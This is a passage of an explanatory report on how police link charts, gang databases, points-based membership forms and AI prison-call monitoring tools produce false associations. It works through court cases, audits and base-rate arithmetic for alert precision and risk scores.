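Software may link everyone in a group photograph to everyone else in it, so a photograph of *n* people creates *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 links. If C posts a photograph of 12 people, that one post creates 66 links. Community detection will then find a tight group of 12, although these people may have met only once.

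Merging groups can connect people who have never met. Suppose A, B and their aunt all phone one another, and so do A, the aunt and the aunt's neighbour, but B and the neighbour have never spoken. The two groups of three share two members, so the rule used in Autocrime, the European platform for intercepted calls, would merge them into a group of four. If a detective then labels the group "A's robbery crew", that label also covers the neighbour.

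### How many people a two-step search brings in

Investigators often expand a chart outward from a suspect. The first step adds everyone who had contact with the suspect, and the second adds everyone who had contact with those people.

Suppose everyone has 50 contacts. The first step brings in A's 50 contacts. Each of them has 49 contacts besides A, so the second step could add 50 × 49 = 2,450 people, for a total of 2,500.

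Real social circles overlap, though. Suppose nine of each person's 49 other contacts already know A. That leaves 40 new names on each of 50 lists, or 2,000 entries. If each new person appears on two lists on average, the second step adds 1,000 people and the search brings in 1,050. In general:

People brought in = *k* + *k*(*k* − 1 − *m*) ÷ *r*

Here *k* is the number of contacts each person has, *m* is how many of those are also A's contacts, and *r* is the average number of lists on which each new person appears.

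| Contacts each (*k*) | Shared with A (*m*) | Lists per new person (*r*) | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 9 | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 150 | 0 | 1 | 150 | 22,350 | 22,500 |
| 150 | 29 | 2 | 150 | 9,000 | 9,150 |

Overlap more than halves the total, but even the smallest search here covers over a thousand people because of one suspect. Tripling each person's number of contacts makes the total about nine times as large, so counting every tag and group chat as a contact could greatly expand the search. With 50 contacts each and no overlap, a third step would take the total past 120,000. In 2014 President Obama limited the National Security Agency's searches of American phone records to two steps instead of three.

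One busy phone number can also fill the results with unrelated people. If A once phoned a pizzeria, the second step may add everyone else who phoned it. Analysts should remove businesses, clinics and helplines before they expand a chart, and record what they removed. They should also have to justify taking the second step.

### How B, C and D acquired their links

B, C and D each have a link for a different reason, and each link has an innocent explanation:

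| Person | What police recorded | Links on the chart | Innocent explanation | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Calls with A, and D's mention of B | B to A, B to D | A and B are cousins | B discusses the robbery on a call, and a person has checked the recording |
| C | A photograph in which C tagged A | C to A | C tagged everyone at a party | Evidence that C helped A prepare for the robbery |
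| D | An interview in which D named B | D to B, and D to A through the case file | D saw something and told police | Evidence that D knew about the robbery beforehand |

D's link exists only because D helped the police. Software that connects names found in the same file will connect D with A and the robbery. Unless the chart labels D as a witness, a detective who looks at it months later may mistake D for one of A's associates.

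Repetition can make an innocent link look much stronger. Suppose A and B went to a family birthday dinner on Friday. C posted a photograph of them at the table. On a tapped call the next day, B thanked A for driving. D told a detective about seeing them together on Friday night. The software now has three accurate sources that connect A with B, and its summary may report that all three confirm the link, even though they describe the same dinner.

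Suppose a detective starts with a 1% chance that B took part in the robbery, and that a report of A and B together is three times as likely if B took part as if B didn't. Three separate meetings would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the chance to about 21%. One dinner multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the chance to about 3%. Even 3% is probably too high, since cousins go to family dinners whether or not they took part in a robbery.

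A checker should group the records by event before counting them, and find out how each source knew about the link. If an officer looks at the chart and writes that B "associates with A", the note adds no evidence. Each link should come with the event, its date, the original source and each person's role, and should show whether someone witnessed the connection or the software inferred it.

### What California's auditors found

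Police were inferring gang membership from friends, photographs and clothes long before they had AI. The next few cases show what happens when an agency's gang database treats contact as evidence of membership, a rule that software can apply to many more people. These databases relied mostly on officers who filled in forms, so the cases don't show how often modern software gets a link wrong.

The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) examined a database of suspected gang members shared by police forces across the state. Officers could normally add anyone who met two of ten criteria, which included wearing gang clothing, spending time in gang areas and associating with documented gang members. A teenager could therefore meet two criteria by living in a gang area with a brother who was already in the database.

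The auditors checked the records of 100 people against the files of four law enforcement agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for including 13 of them. They also lacked support for 131 of the 563 criteria (23%) entered for all 100 people, including 28 of the 98 entries for associating with gang members. Sometimes the file didn't mention anyone else being present.

In one case, Sonoma County recorded that a man had admitted gang membership when he entered jail. In fact, he had said he was not currently a member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only support for listing him was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

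The auditors also found 42 people who, according to the database, were less than a year old when police added them. For 28 of them, the recorded reason was that they had admitted to being gang members. Presumably someone had typed the wrong dates of birth, but a simple automatic check would have caught these entries.

Some of the reasoning was circular. When the auditors questioned an entry based on illegal possession of ammunition, a Sonoma official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime." That assumes the person was a gang member, which the entry was supposed to help establish. A Los Angeles official said that the "reliable source" behind another entry was the officer who had made the decision.

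In the police's defence, 87 of the 100 people had adequate support under the rules, and a shared database can help forces work together on gang crime. But the auditors found four appeal cases that referred to the database to support expert opinions about gang membership, and three agencies that used it for employment or military screening. These uses weaken officials' argument to the auditors that a listing did little harm because it only pointed officers to the original documents.

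The Voice of San Diego's *Scathing Audit Bolsters Critics' Fears* (2016) describes a much more serious consequence for Aaron Harvey, who faced a possible life sentence over shootings that prosecutors accepted he hadn't committed. They argued that he had benefited from the shootings because he and the gunmen belonged to the same gang. Harvey denied being in a gang and said he got into the gang database because police had stopped him dozens of times in his own neighbourhood. A judge dismissed the charges in 2015.

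### Chicago's scattered records

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that police kept gang information in many separate systems, not a single database. There were at least 18 of these systems, according to the office's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's Gang Database*. The review counted 134,000 names, and even police officials weren't sure of all the places where gang data existed, according to The Chicago Reporter's *Watchdog* (2019). CBS News' *Inspector General Urges Overhaul Of Flawed CPD Gang Database* (2019) reports that a 2018 lawsuit had alleged up to 195,000 names.

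An officer who finds the same label in three systems may think that three colleagues reached the same conclusion, when all three entries were copied from one old arrest card. Copies can also spread outside the police. The Daily Line (2019) reports that the Cook County sheriff's office was the most frequent outside user of the police database. The police log listed the city's public schools third, but school officials denied using the database. A police spokesman pointed out that the log also records when agencies view other material, such as school safety plans.

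About 95% of the people listed were Black or Latino, which alone doesn't prove that any particular label was false. But the system can record only the contacts police notice. If officers stop young people more often in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, those young people will have more recorded links than equally sociable teenagers elsewhere.

### Diaz Ortiz and Boston's points

The First Circuit's *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022) shows how a score based on a person's contacts can decide a case. Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador at 16 and went to live with his uncle in East Boston. He later applied for asylum, saying that members of the gang MS-13 had beaten him with a baseball bat and threatened to kill him because of his evangelical faith.

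The immigration judge didn't believe Diaz Ortiz, largely because the Boston police's gang database listed him as a "verified" member of MS-13. Diaz Ortiz had testified that a Christian couldn't belong to the gang, so the judge took his supposed membership as a reason to doubt that he was a Christian.

Boston police gave a person two points for each recorded contact with a known gang member or associate. Six points made someone a gang associate and ten made them a member, so five recorded afternoons in the park with one listed friend could make someone a member. Diaz Ortiz had 21 points from nine encounters, all for being with or near other people. Officers saw him smoking marijuana on some steps, sitting with friends in an empty stadium and standing outside a building where one of the group lived. None of the reports showed him taking part in a crime.

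In November 2017, school police officers chatted with a masked student whom the database listed as an MS-13 member. The student then walked over to some other boys, including Diaz Ortiz. Diaz Ortiz received five points for that instead of the usual two. Another time, police took a bicycle chain and padlock from his backpack, and a federal agent noted that gang members used such chains as weapons. Diaz Ortiz said they were for his bicycle.

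This kind of scoring can spread a label from person to person. Suppose A is on the list and police see B with A five times. B now has ten points and is listed as a member too. Anyone police then see with B five times is also listed, even if they have never met A. Some of the reports on Diaz Ortiz described his companions as "verified" because the same database listed them that way, and the First Circuit found no reason to think their labels had any better basis than his.

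The government replied that at least seven officers, on at least six occasions, had said they knew various people in these groups to be gang members. That would have been strong evidence if each officer had known it from experience, but most of the reports didn't say whether the officer had or was relying on the points system, and no officer testified. If all seven had looked up the same database, their statements would have added nothing to it. For some encounters, the file also contained both a police report and a separate intelligence bulletin, which added documents but no new events.

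The government deported Diaz Ortiz in 2019. In January 2022 the full court ruled for him and ordered new immigration proceedings. The judges found no explanation of how police had assigned points to each kind of conduct, or why ten points should indicate gang membership. They also noted that federal rules for shared intelligence databases require reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in crime, and that associating with suspects isn't enough.

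The ruling still lets immigration judges consider police reports, and an officer who can explain how they know that someone belongs to a gang may be a useful witness. Boston had already changed its rules in 2021 so that reports of street encounters can no longer be the only basis for a listing. Police now need ten points even to call someone an associate, and an analyst and a supervisor must review each submission.

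### The Tren de Aragua form

In March 2025 the federal government began using a points system to decide whom to deport under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. President Trump had invoked it against the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes a form for deciding whether someone belongs to the gang. The form applies to Venezuelans aged 14 or over who are not American citizens or permanent residents.

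Eight points or more normally "validate" someone as a member. With six or seven, an officer may still do so after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. With five or fewer, the officer should not do so for the time being. These are some of the items that social media, phones and intercepted calls could supply:

| Evidence | Category on the form | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The person admits membership to an officer, even unknowingly on an intercepted call | Self-admission | 10 |
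| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | Documents and communications | 10 |
| Written or electronic messages with known members | Documents and communications | 6 |
| Tattoos that show membership or loyalty | Symbolism | 4 |
| Social media posts that show gang symbols or activity with known members | Symbolism | 2 |
| A group photograph with two or more known members | Association | 2 |
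| Living with known members | Association | 2 |

The form has some safeguards. A supervisor must approve every decision, and may ask for more evidence or an interview. At least one scoring category must involve conduct or information from the past five years. If all of someone's points come from symbolism and association, the officer must consult a supervisor and the lawyers before deciding, even if the total is eight or more.

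Suppose E, a 22-year-old Venezuelan barber, texts two regular customers about their appointments, and someone photographs the three of them at a football match. Police have listed both customers as known members. The texts score six points even if they never mention the gang, because the form covers messages that "discuss business with, and/or are communicating with, known members". The photograph adds two points, and with a total of eight, the form directs the officer to validate E as a member.

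The extra consultation isn't required, because the texts count as communications, not association. If E also posts the photograph, it can score another two points as a social media post, so the same picture counts twice. A sensible supervisor might refuse to approve the result, but the form doesn't require anyone to record what the texts said or how the customers came to be "known" members.

The form's stronger items, such as a conviction for gang activity, are reasonable evidence. Its main flaw is that weak signs can add up to the same total. Some were very weak. The Miami Herald reported that immigration agents had flagged Venezuelans over tattoos of animals, basketball symbols and reggaeton lyrics. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), a timeline of the policy and the lawsuits over it, includes a Guardian report on official documents that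 linked the gang to emojis such as trains and strawberries. Gang experts called the claims baseless. Good Morning America's *Documents show Trump admin identifies Venezuelan gang members* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union argued in court that the agencies' intelligence on the gang was "internally contradictory".

### Challenges in court, 2025 and 2026

The guidance said that people identified as members had no right to a hearing or an appeal. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that they must receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal. By then the government had flown more than 200 Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, where most stayed until a prisoner exchange in July.

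In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had denied due process to 137 of the men it had deported under the Act. Two months later the judge ordered the government to help those who wanted to return to challenge their removal. In March 2026 one of the deported men, Neiyerver Adrián Leon Rengel, sued for at least $1.3 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. He says officials wrongly identified him as a gang member and that he spent four months in the Salvadoran prison.

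Another case might have settled whether the president could use the Act this way. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed it in August 2026 because the government had deported the three plaintiffs, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). No court in these cases tested how often the form is wrong. The right to a hearing still matters because it gives someone like E a chance to show a judge that the messages were about haircuts.

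In April 2025 a group of New Yorkers filed a federal class action over the city police department's gang database, which they say discriminates against Black and Latino people.

### Jelani Henry's likes

Jelani Henry grew up in Harlem, where his brother Asheem joined a local crew, a loose group of young men from the same block or housing development. Police arrested Jelani as a teenager over a shooting outside a public housing development, and prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder. The police cited an eyewitness and Jelani's "likes" on a crew's Facebook photographs, according to The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing*.

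The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Manhattan district attorney portrayed Henry as a known member of a violent gang because of his likes and group photographs. He had no criminal record, but a judge denied him bail. He spent 19 months in the Rikers Island jail complex, nine of them in solitary confinement, before the case was dismissed.

Henry said that if he didn't like the crew's posts, "people are gonna ask you why," the Washington Examiner reports. Liking a post could therefore be a way to avoid trouble with the crew. The photographs also had an ordinary explanation, since they showed him with other young people from the neighbourhood, some of whom belonged to the crew.

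The likes weren't the only evidence, and it's impossible to know how much they influenced the bail decision. But the gunman was described as a tall, light-skinned Black man in a hoodie, which would fit a great many people in Harlem. Evidence that Henry belonged to a crew could make that description seem to point to him, even though it didn't show where he was during the shooting.

Colorlines' *How Police Are Using Social Media to Lock Up Harlem Teens* quotes a report that New York police and prosecutors used fake accounts to befriend teenagers and get around their privacy settings. One indictment discussed the activity of crew members as young as ten. In 2014, after watching social media for four years, police arrested 103 alleged gang members from Harlem housing developments. If software had collected the posts, it could have mapped which posts every teenager in those developments had liked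 in much less time.

### What research on shootings can support

The sociologist Andrew Papachristos and his colleagues have shown that shootings are concentrated among people who are socially connected, often more than would be expected from their ages or addresses.

In a 2012 study, Papachristos, Anthony Braga and David Hureau examined 763 people in Boston's Cape Verdean community. They built the network from police records of people seen together, the same kind of record that later gave Diaz Ortiz his points. One connected network contained 85% of the gunshot injuries in the sample. A person's odds of being shot fell by about 25% with each extra step between them and the nearest gunshot victim. In a 2014 study of a Chicago neighbourhood, Papachristos and Christopher Wildeman found that 41% of gun homicides occurred in a network containing less than 4% of the population.

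The largest of these studies appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017. Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Papachristos linked people whom Chicago police had arrested together for the same offence between 2006 and early 2014. They studied the largest connected network, of 138,163 people. Of these, 9,773 were shot, in a total of 11,123 shootings.

The researchers then treated gun violence like an infectious disease. In their model, a shooting raises the risk for people close to the victim, and the extra risk fades with time and with distance in the network. They estimated that contagion accounted for 63% of the shootings. On average, a victim was shot 125 days after the person who had most exposed them to the risk.

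The network also improved predictions. Each day, the researchers used their models to pick the 1% of people at highest risk. A model based on demographics such as age and neighbourhood predicted 475 of the shootings over the whole period. Adding the network raised this to 728. This improvement could help a city decide whom to offer protection, counselling or a place to stay.

The same numbers show why a link is poor evidence against an individual. About 93% of the people in the network weren't shot during those eight years, and the best model missed more than 93% of the shootings. The researchers also can't be sure that one shooting led to another, because friends often share dangers the data doesn't record, such as a feud on their street. The links came from joint arrests, which are much more specific than a like or a tag, so the results may not apply to a network drawn from social media.

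Most importantly, the study predicted only who would be shot. Police can easily blur the line between likely victims and likely offenders, as Chicago's did with a risk list that covered both. Programmes that offer help can also bring people under suspicion. Philadelphia's Focused Deterrence programme offered support and gave warnings to people whom police associated with violent groups. The Appeal reports that officers searched social media for signs of gang ties and added what they found to gang databases. One officer testified that he had linked a young man to a gang largely because of photographs, tweets and an appearance in a friend's music video.

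If someone shot A, B might well be in more danger than the average person of the same age. A violence prevention worker could reasonably phone B and offer help. If B turned out to be safe, the call would have caused little more than an awkward conversation, provided that the worker kept B's name out of police files. But a detective couldn't tell from B's higher risk of being shot whether B took part in the robbery. The detective would need evidence of what B did, such as a witness who saw B at the shop or a recording in which B discusses the plan.

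## Work out how many alerts and risk scores are wrong

Software that classifies 99% of calls correctly can still be wrong about most of the calls it flags. Nearly all the calls in a prison archive are innocent, so if the software wrongly flags even a small percentage of them, those false alerts can outnumber the calls that concern a crime. A buyer or a judge should ask for the three numbers that determine how bad the problem is.

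### The calculation

- The *base rate* is the share of all calls, posts or people examined that really are what the system looks for.
- The *detection rate* is the share of relevant calls that the software flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent calls that the software flags.

Together they give the *precision*, which is the share of alerts that are correct:

Precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

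Suppose a prison system records a million calls, and 1,000 of them discuss a crime. The software flags 99% of those and correctly ignores 99% of the rest. It raises 990 correct alerts and misses ten calls. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent calls, which adds 9,990 false alerts. Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts are correct, so the precision is 9%. If police know nothing else about a flagged call, it is probably innocent.

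The same software does much better when relevant calls are more common:

| Relevant calls in a million | Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

A buyer can learn almost nothing from a claim of high "accuracy" when few calls discuss a crime. If 1,000 calls in a million do, a program that never raises an alert is 99.9% accurate.

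Finding more of the relevant calls barely helps either, because precision would still be 9% even if the software found all 1,000. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 50%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise precision to 91%. A good modern model may achieve a rate that low on some kinds of call, but an agency can't know without testing the model on its own recordings.

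A precision of 9% can still be useful. An officer who picked calls at random would have to listen to about 1,000 to find one that discussed a crime, while an officer who worked through the alerts would have to listen to about 11. That saves a lot of work if the officer only listens and moves on, but the officer still hears about ten private conversations that don't discuss a crime for each one that does.

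### How often a wiretap picks up evidence

Wiretaps give the best public evidence about base rates, because American prosecutors must report how many communications they intercepted and how many were incriminating. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, which ran for 47 days on average. The largest, in a Massachusetts drug investigation, picked up 315,815 messages in 98 days, or more than 3,000 a day.

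Comparitech, a consumer technology website, added up the official tables for 2019. It counted 27.4 million intercepted communications, about 5,900 per order, of which 13% were incriminating. These totals need some caution, because it counted 4,655 orders while the official report had initially listed 3,225, and Comparitech's own state-by-state table gives a share of 12.5%. Either way, only about one communication in eight was incriminating. The official *Wiretap Report 2005* gave a higher share for that year, 22%.

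The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder calculated in *Warranted wiretapping* that the average wiretap in 2020 picked up just over 5,000 non-incriminating communications, more than twice as many as in 2010. It linked the increase to the spread of smartphones.

"Incriminating" has a loose meaning in these figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reporting Instructions* (2012) define an incriminating interception as one "which can be used as evidence". The prosecutor counts these interceptions, and no court checks the total. Zuckerman Spaeder quotes a Federal Judicial Center study warning that every county prosecutor may interpret the form differently. Some prosecutors don't send it in on time, and the courts had received no data from prosecutors for 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025.

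Even so, a base rate of 13% is high enough for alerts to work well. Software that was right 99% of the time on both kinds of call would have a precision of 94%, and software that was right only 90% of the time would still have a precision of 57%. Wiretaps have a high base rate because a judge has already found probable cause to believe that the phone will carry conversations about a crime. Nobody makes that judgement about each prisoner's calls home. If the base rate in a prison archive were 0.1%, the software that was right 90% of the time would have a precision below 1%.

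The share of communications that are incriminating also varies widely between wiretaps. In one New York drug case that Comparitech describes, police intercepted nearly 46,500 communications, and only 0.8% were incriminating. The software that was right 99% of the time would have had a precision of about 44% there. In a Nevada case, 30% were incriminating, and its precision would have been about 98%. A company could honestly report either result, so a buyer needs to know which calls the company tested the software on.

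### Verus and its missing error rates

LEO Technologies, also called LeoTech, sells Verus, the prison-call tool that some states used to track coronavirus. In May 2026 the company won a five-year, $106 million contract with the Federal Bureau of Prisons, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026). The contract covers transcribing, translating, searching and analyzing prisoners' communications.

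Suffolk County, New York, began testing Verus in 2019. The sheriff had asked the federal government for $700,000 and described the system as a key tool against gangs and violent crime. The Star's *‘Scary and chilling’* (2021) reports that the jail scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month, on a much wider range of subjects than these, based on records obtained by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. If calls averaged ten minutes, that would be 60,000 calls a month, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 600 false alerts a month, or 20 a day. There is no published count of the leads this scanning produced, so outsiders can't judge whether it was worthwhile.

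On its website, LeoTech claims national totals of more than a billion processed calls and more than 33,000 "notable incidents", or about one incident for every 30,000 calls. But it doesn't define what counts as a notable incident or say how many alerts staff had to check to find the 33,000. The share of alerts that led to an incident would be about 11% if Verus raised 300,000 alerts, but only 0.1% if it raised 33 million.

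The totals may not be reliable. The web page still had Latin placeholder text and gave the number of hours that prisoners spend on the phone each year as "$627M+". LeoTech uses the same figure elsewhere for the staff costs that its video product could free up for other work, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

LeoTech's pages on Verus give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or precision. The omission matters most when a company claims its software can understand hidden meanings. On its product page, *VerusAI*, LeoTech says that prisoners may say "birthday cake" when they mean drugs, and promises that the software works this out from the context.

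Suppose 1,000 calls from a prison mention a birthday cake, and ten of them are really about drugs. Software that is right 90% of the time flags nine of the ten drug calls, but it also flags 99 of the 990 calls in which families are talking about a cake, so only one alert in 12 is correct.

Some false alerts do little harm. In 2022 LeoTech said that Verus sent alerts for words related to suicide. If 11 alerts lead staff to check on 11 prisoners and one is in danger, finding that prisoner justifies the other ten conversations. An agency should report precision separately for each purpose, because a useful suicide alert doesn't make a drug alert reliable.

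### Finding a voice that doesn't want to be found

On 27 July 2026 LeoTech launched Verus Voice AI, which alerts prison staff when a caller's voice doesn't seem to match the owner of the personal identification number (PIN) used for the call. Prisoners usually enter a PIN before a call, and some use another prisoner's to hide their identity. The software builds a profile of each voice from recorded calls. Biometric Update reports that it can also connect one person's voice across different conversations.

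*New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) compared LeoTech's press release with its product page. LeoTech stressed "built-in safeguards" in the press release and promised that qualified staff would review every finding before anyone acted on it. It invited agencies on the product page to "upload any voice sample and instantly search for matches across all conversations". Elsewhere on its site, it offers to identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified".

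To check a PIN, the software compares the speaker with one stored voice, but an archive search compares a sample with every voice the archive holds, so it has many more chances to make a wrong match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons. If a detective uploaded a recording of B and searched 100,000 voices, the list would include about 100 wrong people and at most one right one.

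Software that checks whether a caller's voice matches their PIN may fail to recognise the rightful caller, perhaps because of a cold or a bad line. If this happens 1% of the time, the software would wrongly flag about 600 calls a month for PIN abuse at a jail with 60,000 monthly calls. It can also mistake one voice for another, even though prisoners can't share or swap voices as they can PINs, as Tim Anderson, a senior vice president at LeoTech, pointed out. The company's launch claims, as Biometric Update reports them, include no figure for how often such mistakes happen.

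The product also departs from LEO Technologies' earlier defense of Verus. The company had said that Verus was not voice recognition software or a biometric tool, and that it considered only the words on a call, "not the caller's identity". An agency that approved Verus on that basis should reconsider its approval before adding voice identification.

### What a risk score predicts

A risk score is harder to check than an alert because it concerns the future. It must be tied to a specific event and period, since "high risk" could mean a 5% chance of being shot within a year or a 40% chance of any arrest within five years, and police should react differently to each. If the score is meant as a probability, it can be tested by checking whether about 50 of every 1,000 people given a 5% risk of being shot within a year are shot in that year. Statisticians call a score that passes this test *calibrated*.

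The share of correct predictions depends heavily on the period they cover. The best model in the Chicago network study picked about 1,400 people a day, and only about one in 5,700 of those picked was shot that day. If the same people had stayed on the list for a year, the figure would have been about 6%. Both rates are far above an average resident's risk over the same period.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

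Chicago's police built one of the best-documented risk lists. It used police records rather than calls or posts, but its history shows what can happen to any score given to a person.

The first version, in 2013, named 426 people. It relied heavily on whom they had been arrested with, and whether any of those people had since been killed. A later version gave scores from 0 to 500. The city's description of it listed eight inputs:

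- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for illegal possession or use of weapons
- drug arrests
- the trend in recent criminal activity
- gang affiliation

Being a victim could therefore raise a person's score, and so could a gang label from the city's scattered and unreliable records.

The list was supposed to prevent shootings. An evaluator's article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes a plan to send people letters listing their criminal history, the punishments they would face for another offence, and contact details for social services. There was some reason for hope, because a 2009 study had found that meetings with a similar warning could cut returns to prison by as much as 30%.

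The list did not achieve this. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared the 426 people on the list with others whose records made them about as likely to be on it, using five outcomes related to gun violence. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers separately checked the city's homicide trend and found no effect.

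Interviews suggested that the arrests happened because, after a shooting, police investigated people on the list first, according to Privacy International's *Chicago violence prediction list fails to deliver*. Police were using a list of people who might need help as a list of suspects.

The police objected that the study had not tested the predictive model, and they were partly right. Saunders and colleagues compared listed people with others at similar risk, so equal rates of injury show that being listed didn't protect people, not that the model had picked the wrong ones. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the researchers, also blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction. But even if a score is accurate, a department that uses it needs separate evidence that using it does some good.

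By July 2018 the police had scored nearly 400,000 people, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020). They scored everyone they arrested between August 2012 and June 2018, whether or not a court convicted them. Roughly 3,000 people were shot in Chicago in 2018. Even if all of them had been on the list, over 99% of the people with a score would not have been shot that year. Many people on the list had low scores, so that percentage is a poor estimate for the highest tier. The police could have published, for each tier, how many people were shot and how many shot someone else.

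The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the list and a successor model. The department had received $3.8 million in federal grants to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The office found that the scores and risk tiers were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training, and that the department did not adequately control who could see the scores, inside or outside the department. It also warned that police interventions may have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

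The police had already ended the list quietly in November 2019. They had kept it largely secret until 2017, when they released a version of the data after the Sun-Times sued. So for most of the time the list existed, someone with a high score had little chance of learning their score, let alone correcting it.

### How attention raises a score

A risk score can also lead police to gather evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose B and a neighbour each commit ten minor offences a year, such as drinking in a park. Police notice three of a person's ten offences if they are watching that person and one if they aren't, and they watch whoever has more records. B starts with one record because of the link to A, and the neighbour starts with none.

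After a year, B has four records and the neighbour has one. After five years, B has 16 and the neighbour has five. They behaved identically, but a score built from police records would rate B as a much greater risk. The score would also seem to predict well, because police do add more records for B each year, but it would wrongly imply that the two behave differently.

The same thing can happen with calls. If an alert leads an officer to listen to more of B's calls, the officer is more likely to hear something that sounds suspicious. Software trained on what officers marked as useful could then learn to flag callers like B more often. LeoTech advertises that Verus "learns continuously", so a buyer should ask what it learns from and whether that includes innocent calls that nobody flagged.

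Arrests are a particularly bad measure of success. *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, criticised the Chicago police for citing the share of arrested people who were already on the list as proof of its accuracy. If police go to the people on the list first, that share will rise even if the list is no better than chance at identifying offenders.

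In principle, extra police attention could instead deter people from crime. They would then have fewer recorded offences, which would make a good prediction look like a false alarm. Either way, police have changed the outcome they want to measure, so they need to compare these people with others whom they didn't treat differently because of the score.

### Does a human reviewer fix this?

Companies often reply that alerts only rank calls for a person to review. LeoTech says, "AI recommends, humans decide." Review can help a great deal. In the million-call example, if reviewers check all 10,980 alerts and are also right 99% of the time, they would keep 980 of the correct alerts and only about 100 of the false ones, raising the precision from 9% to 91%.

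That calculation holds only if reviewers make different mistakes from the software. A reviewer who listens to the whole conversation may realise that the speakers mean an actual birthday cake. A reviewer who sees only a transcript, an AI summary and a red warning may repeat the software's mistake, because errors in the transcript affect both judgments. A second AI model that reads the same transcript has the same weakness. An agency should therefore record what reviewers saw and whether they listened to the recording before they saw the software's conclusion.

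Reviewers also need enough time. At five minutes per alert, 10,980 alerts take 915 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. An agency with one spare officer will have to skip alerts, rush them, or raise the threshold so that the software flags fewer calls but misses more of the relevant ones.

The rejection rate, the share of alerts that human reviewers reject, is a simple test of whether they check alerts carefully. If only 9% of alerts are correct, careful reviewers should reject about 91% of them. If an agency's reviewers reject only 5%, either the software is exceptionally good or the reviewers approve almost everything. The agency can find out which by adding calls it knows are innocent to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. LeoTech promises human review for its voice product too, but neither its Verus pages nor the launch coverage gives a rejection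 rate.

Someone also has to check the calls the software never flagged. Otherwise the agency can work out the software's precision but not its detection rate, and will never learn about the people the software should have helped. LeoTech says staff review fewer than 3% of prisoners' calls, and uses this to argue for AI. The low review rate also means nobody knows how many relevant calls are among the rest.

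A small random sample of unflagged calls isn't enough to show how many relevant calls the software missed. Under the 3 ÷ *n* rule for checking transcripts, even if 300 unflagged calls contained nothing relevant, the software could still have missed nearly 9,900 calls in the million-call example, ten times as many as it found. A better check adds calls that scored just below the threshold and some scripted calls in which volunteers discuss an invented crime. Scripted calls tend to be easier than real ones, so a system that misses them will probably do worse on real calls, but one that catches them isn't necessarily good.

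### What a fair test needs

In August 2026 the sheriff in New Orleans signed a contract with Bancroft Global for AI that will listen to prisoners' calls. WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reports that she hopes to learn about criminal networks and find deputies who smuggle contraband. A jail like this could test the software on its own lawful recordings before relying on any alert. It would first have to define in writing what counts as a relevant call, because "suspicious" is too vague for two listeners to apply in the same way.

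Because relevant calls are so rare, the jail should draw separate random samples of alerts and unflagged calls. Listeners should receive the two samples mixed together, without the software's scores or summaries, and decide whether each call fits the definition. Two people should judge each call separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The jail should then adjust the totals to match the whole archive. If listeners check 500 random alerts and find 45 correct, the estimated precision is 9%, and the true figure is probably between 7% and 12%.

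The jail must also fix the threshold, the score above which the software flags a call, before the test begins. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. If the software flags calls above 50, it finds 99% of relevant calls but also flags 5% of innocent ones. If it flags only calls above 90, it finds 60% of relevant calls and flags 0.1% of innocent ones. A vendor could advertise 99% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate by taking each figure from a different threshold, even though no single threshold achieves both.

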